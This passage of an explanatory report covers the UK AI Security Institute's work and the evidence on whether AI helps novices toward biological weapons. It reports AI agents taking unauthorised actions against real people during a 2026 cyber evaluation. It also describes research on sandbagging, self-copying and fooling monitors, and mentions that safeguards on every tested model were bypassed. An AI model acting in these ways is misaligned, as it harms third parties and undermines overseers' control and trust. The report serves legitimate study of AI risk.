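Biology also appears much less often than cyber security in the institute's publications. Between January and late October 2026, ten posts on AISI's website had "cyber" in the title and only two had "biological", both published on the same day. The biology team may produce less, or it may publish a smaller share of its work because the subject is more sensitive.

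### What happened to loss of control

The institute continued to work on loss of control, which was half of the Bletchley agenda, although Kyle's list of examples in February 2025 did not include it. In 2024 the institute's tests had covered the subject under the name "autonomous systems", meaning AI that can act for itself in ways that might limit human oversight. In March 2025, less than a month after the announcement in Munich, the institute published its approach to technical solutions for both misuse and loss of control.

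This side of the institute has grown considerably. One team studies "control", meaning methods for keeping an AI system in check even if it is trying to misbehave. Others test whether models can copy themselves to new computers, whether they would sabotage safety research, and whether the systems companies use to monitor their own AI can be fooled. In February 2026 the institute announced grants for 60 alignment projects. The programme's funding, including money from partners, had reached £27 million.

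Some of the work serves both halves of the agenda, misuse and control. The institute studies "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. If a model hid its knowledge of biology, this control problem would produce a reassuring score on a misuse test.

During a routine AISI cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, tightened the security of its testing and investigated why one of the models involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted an attack through other people's software. The incident cast doubt on the Bletchley roundtable's view that existing systems were relatively easy to control.

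### Size, money and partners in late 2026

The institute had 23 technical researchers in early 2024 and more than 30 that May. By 2026 it had about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, according to The Indian Express. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was to receive about $10 million that year. The British figure appears to cover several years, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference somewhat, but the British institute is clearly much larger.

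The institute's partners include the American centre, with which it tested a Chinese model's cyber abilities in July 2026, and the governments of Germany and Australia. It also has research agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which build the kind of AI models it tests. Such agreements give the institute access and expertise, but also a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it is supposed to examine.

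In late October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The government also promised £65 million for monitoring diseases and developing treatments, and £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab.

The lab will be an independent non-profit body, modelled partly on the institute. Its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments, according to the government text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. OpenAI and Anthropic have together committed up to £200 million, mostly in credits for using their models, along with computing power and technical help. That is twice the government's contribution, although companies can overvalue contributions of their own products.

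The division of labour is sensible because testing whether a model could help an attacker is different work from using one to find a vaccine. It also returns to the view of the June 2023 Biological Security Strategy, in which AI was mainly a means of protection. Matt Clifford had warned on television that same month about AI and weapons recipes. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that he welcomed the lab in his role as Anthropic's head of international affairs.

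## Have later tests borne out the 2023 claims?

Later tests have borne out the 2023 claims only in part. By late 2026 researchers had good evidence that chatbots help untrained people plan laboratory work considerably more than a search engine does. Evidence that chatbots help them carry out the work was much weaker. In the largest public laboratory trial, novices who used AI finished the main tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet. But the models in that trial dated from mid-2025, and newer ones seem to give better advice.

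Most statements about biology in the summit papers were about what AI could or might do, and no test can refute statements of that kind. Three claims were definite enough to check: that AI lowers the barriers for less skilled attackers, that it gives them help web search does not, and that the danger grows as models improve. In the discussion paper, officials had left the comparison with web search open.

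Researchers have tested these claims with written questions, experimental plans and harmless laboratory work. So far, AI has seemed to help less in tests that are closer to real laboratory work.

### The first controlled studies

Within three months of the summit, RAND published the comparison that was missing in 2023. RAND had small groups plan a biological attack on paper, some with language models and others with only the internet. The final report, quoted in *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. RAND concluded that the models available at the time did not measurably change the risk.

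OpenAI published its own study on 31 January 2024. It randomly assigned 100 biologists and students to use either the internet alone or the internet with GPT-4 for tasks on creating a biological threat. OpenAI reported "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought both conclusions might be overstated because the researchers had tested whether people could find information, not whether they could make anything. Critics also disputed OpenAI's statistical correction. Such corrections reduce the risk of mistaking luck for an effect when researchers measure many outcomes at once, but a strict correction can also hide a real effect.

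The sceptical reading held for most of 2024. In December, a review titled *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that publicly available models did not meaningfully increase the risk of someone planning and carrying out an attack, compared with having the internet. An American government commission on biotechnology had reached much the same view in January. The review also noted that researchers had no detailed model of how better access to information changes the chance of success across all the stages of an attack, and they still lack one today.

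### Written tests

Models have improved fastest at answering questions. In April 2025, researchers from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and other institutions released the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about failed experiments. In a typical question, the test-taker reads what somebody did in the laboratory and identifies the most likely fault. The researchers wanted problems that people could not solve with a search engine, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*.

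Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. Scores also rose quickly between versions of the same model, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet going from 26.9% to 33.6% between June and October 2024. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that by 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about level with teams of top virologists.

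The UK AI Security Institute found a similar trend with its private questions. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, as its first public overview of two years of testing. People with doctorates averaged 38% on the biology questions. Models first beat them in early 2024, and by 2025 the best scored up to 60% higher, for a score of about 61%. The gap was wider on questions about faults in biology experiments, where experts averaged 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, for a score of more than 80%. In mid-2025 models also overtook experts at diagnosing problems from photographs, which a beginner can take without knowing technical vocabulary.

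These results make it hard to argue that models merely produce plausible nonsense about biology, but they do not measure uplift.

The institute therefore also tested people. It asked non-experts to write a plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory, some with frontier models and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are successes divided by failures, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20 in 100 people could write a feasible plan with the internet alone, about 54 in 100 could do so with AI. If only 2 in 100 could with the internet alone, about 9 in 100 could with AI.

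This is the clearest evidence that AI adds something to web search, because even the low end of the interval is a large effect. The result depends on how reliably the institute can recognise a feasible plan. The institute marks plans on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means something essential is missing. It checked the scale by carrying out selected AI-written plans in a laboratory.

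Scale Labs, the research division of the American company Scale AI, reached a similar conclusion in a study with SecureBio and academics from Oxford and Berkeley. Non-experts with AI consistently did better on written biosecurity tasks than people who could only search the internet, and on several tests the non-experts with AI also did better than trained experts. The models' refusals did not seem to hinder the non-experts much.

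The participants nevertheless got much less from the models than the models could provide. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models score roughly twice that on their own. This may be partly because the novices used older models, and partly because beginners ask worse questions and struggle to judge the answers.

### The laboratory trial

From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks trying to teach themselves molecular biology. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most earlier hands-on studies were short or involved ten people or fewer.

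The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus. The researchers gave them an equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Participants had to find a method, choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work without human help. They could try each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

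The AI group could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The trial therefore measured how much the models could help without those filters, which may be more than the help an ordinary user could get.

The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. The table compares the result with what the researchers assumed when they planned the trial and with a survey of biology experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

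| Completion of the three central tasks | With AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

Almost everybody failed, with or without AI. The forecasters had expected AI to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, but the rate was 1.4 points lower in the group with AI than in the group without it.

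AI did appear to help with parts of the work. 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, though the researchers tested only for improvement, which makes significance easier to reach. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

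After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, the true figure has a 95% probability of lying in that range, which runs from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling and includes no effect. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI increased the chance of success at all.

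An estimate made after the fact deserves less trust than the preregistered outcome, because the researchers could have analysed the data in many ways. They checked several versions of the model and got similar overall results. A 1.4-fold gain at each of three tasks also does not necessarily make someone 2.7 times as likely to finish all three. For the three central tasks, the same model's estimate was only a 1.32-fold gain.

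### What the trial rules out

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025. A standard calculation from the completion figures gives a 95% interval for the difference between the groups, from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better. The 15-point gain that forecasters expected is well outside that interval. Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, claims only "some confidence" that the effect was not large.

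The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers calculated that, because so few people finished, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. They had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. They did not claim to have proved that AI gave novices no help.

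The result is also a poor guide to how often a real attacker would succeed. The participants did not have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory or hide what they were doing. They did each task separately and never had to combine the tasks into one process, and the researchers had simplified some of the work. All this made success easier in both groups. But the sessions added up to only 156 hours, and a determined person could spend much longer.

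Participants may also have used AI poorly. They had four hours of training with it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although that is an obvious way to find out what has gone wrong with an experiment. In a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, one of the people who ran the trial accepted that it might understate what models can do in practice. He still thought the results implied a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from written tests. Several of those experts had revised their estimates somewhat downwards.

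However, better use of AI might not have changed much. Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. But in its own laboratory studies, the UK AI Security Institute found that novices could succeed at hard tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It has not published numbers for those studies, and it did not report a comparison with people who had only the internet. Determination might also explain the link between use and success, because more determined people might both ask more questions and persist longer at the bench.

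The trial's biggest limitation is that the models were out of date by the time the results appeared. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and participants could use two of them in the final weeks. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR's post proposed a new trial every six months, with quicker written tests in between. Without a repeat, the February 2026 result cannot establish how much a model from late 2026 would help a novice.

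### Wrong advice or missing skill?

Whether the result will last depends on why people failed. A better chatbot might make little difference if they lacked hands-on skill, but it might help if the earlier chatbot's answers misled them.

In November 2026 SecureBio and RAND published a new analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). It focused on the task of assembling pieces of DNA. Before any practical work, participants had to choose the correct pieces and a suitable method, which is the kind of problem a language model should be able to solve.

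In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials chose the right ones. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most people failed at the lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues noticed that many had ordered several pieces, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 people used the right pieces in their final attempts, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. So 12 of the 29 people with a workable plan succeeded, or 41%, about twice the 21% that the original figures implied.

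The researchers attributed much of this to bad advice. They found that mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled badly written questions much worse. They concluded that later trials could find more uplift.

That is plausible, but it is still a prediction about people based on tests of advice. The 29 who had a workable plan may also have been more careful or more able than the rest, so giving everyone a correct plan might not raise the success rate to 41%. Estimating uplift would also require knowing how much of the internet group's failure came from bad plans. Hong and colleagues reported that both groups asked for the correct materials at similar rates, which suggests choosing them was hard for both groups.

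In the new analysis of this task, more than half of the people who got as far as ordering materials failed before their laboratory skill could matter. This weakens the popular reading among commentators that the trial's low completion rate confirmed laboratory skill as the obstacle. The participants seem to have noticed something similar. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group's belief that chatbots were useful fell, while the internet group became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

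### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Specialists had argued for years about how much tacit knowledge protects against biological weapons. Long before today's chatbots, Revill and Jefferson argued that information technology had already eroded some of this tacit knowledge, and that people discussing bioterrorism often misunderstood the concept.

RAND published a much more forceful version of that argument on 31 December 2025. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) claimed that safety assessments had relied too heavily on tacit knowledge and so created a false sense of security. They drew on history and on conversations with chatbots. A Norwegian ultranationalist had done complex chemical work to make an explosive, and scientists had written down in considerable detail the steps for producing contagious viruses. From such cases they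 identified what a technical project needs to succeed, and argued that language models can put those requirements into words.

They then asked three models from 2024 about producing a known virus and judged the models' guidance accurate. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated person in developing a biological weapon.

The conversations are evidence that models could provide accurate instructions, and the institute's tests support that. The conclusion about motivated users goes beyond this evidence, because no novice followed the instructions in this study and nobody compared them with what a search engine would have provided. The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult chemistry without a chatbot, but it doesn't show the same for biology.

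Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose doubts about AI and chemical weapons predate the summit, takes the opposite view. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that people have predicted since the 1980s that each new technology would put biological weapons within reach of amateurs. She also argues that past programmes struggled for other reasons. Her main example is a Soviet weapon that one institute designed and another site had to produce. The second site had samples and extensive instructions, but production took five years, and the staff needed in-person help from the scientists who had designed the weapon.

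She also thinks that people who play down tacit knowledge define it too narrowly, as tips that someone could write down. Some skills are unconscious, so an expert cannot describe them. Others belong to a team and disappear when the team breaks up. Because water, equipment and supplies differ between laboratories, even perfect instructions need adapting. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, adds that current AI training does not capture physical skills, which people learn from a mentor.

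The Soviet example is persuasive about large programmes but less so about a small group, which might not need industrial quantities or a weapon that an army could store. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's wider objection applies to groups of any size: a biological agent still has to be made into a weapon, and most studies of AI cover only the early stages. None of the trials described above tested release or production at scale.

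The laboratory trial partly supports each side. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye. That suggests beginners can pick up some tacit knowledge without a teacher, as Brent and McKelvey would expect. But this group learned without AI, and if tacit knowledge is a weak barrier even for someone with a search engine, AI has less of a barrier to remove. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, which fits the view that people learn physical skills better by watching than by reading.

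Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also warned that a beginner could not recognise a mistake in a chatbot's instructions. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many participants could not do so. The two sides draw different conclusions from this. Models can stop making mistakes, so this part of the barrier may disappear, but the need for the unconscious skills and teamwork that she describes would remain.

### Has the risk grown with the capability?

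Models have clearly become more capable in biology since 2023. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition of the scientific review that governments commissioned at Bletchley, found growing evidence that general-purpose AI was lowering some barriers to chemical and biological weapons for both novices and experts. It added that rapid progress on tests was making it harder to rule out large-scale risks from models in the near future, but acknowledged that important evidence about attackers and their difficulties was secret. Citing the 2026 edition, Hong and colleagues observe that few people have studied whether good test scores lead to better work in a laboratory.

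OpenAI has applied its biological risk threshold as a precaution since July 2025, and Anthropic and Google also strengthened their safeguards that year. The Hindustan Times reported that the companies acted because they could no longer rule out that their models would help someone with little scientific background develop a biological weapon.

"Could no longer rule out" is a weaker claim than it may sound. As METR's post explains, companies used to take reassurance from written tests on which models scored below experts. Once models outscored the experts, the tests no longer gave that reassurance, but a high score did not prove that a novice could build anything. Adding safeguards was sensible, since effective ones take months to develop, but the decision is not independent evidence of uplift.

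In its 2026 system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, Anthropic separates help with known weapons from help with novel ones. The distinction matters because the trials with novices concern only known methods. METR warned in its post that trials of whether AI helps expert teams with novel designs would be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

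There are signs that AI is also becoming more useful for novel designs. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used specialised models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. RAND's *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven AI agents could choose and operate biological tools. The agents managed the first interactions, which could eventually reduce the expertise needed to use such tools. The researchers did not claim that the agents could design a weapon, and recommended tests specifically of design. The UK institute's December 2025 report had likewise found that models could retrieve genetic sequences but struggled to put a complete design together.

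Risk also depends on whether an attacker can access a model's dangerous capabilities. The UK institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. For biological misuse, however, this took an expert 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, are only four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

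In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on a test. Models have since reached about that level on the Virology Capabilities Test, so the condition appears to hold. But the 1.5% figure is a judgement about what a test score implies, not a measured risk, and experts greatly overestimated how much AI would help the novices in the laboratory trial.

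A fivefold rise is also much larger than the 1.4-fold gain that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task. Both figures could still be right if newer models help more, if small gains accumulate over the many stages of an attack, or if AI encourages more people to try. Researchers have not measured any of these effects well.

The two to three years in Amodei's 2023 forecast to American senators ended in July 2026. By then, public evidence had not established that any model could fill in every missing step in producing a biological weapon, and the 2025 trial is evidence that the models of that summer could not. This does not prove him wrong, because he forecast a risk rather than a certainty.

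No one had carried out an AI-enabled biological attack by February 2026, according to Transformer. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research which found that Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots, including for designing explosives. In the same article, Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety said he expected a major disruption involving AI and biology, possibly a real bioweapon incident, within a year.

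The absence of an attack is only weak evidence that the risk is low. The chance of three years passing without a large human-caused epidemic would be about 99% if the annual risk were 0.3%, and about 96% if it were 1.5%.
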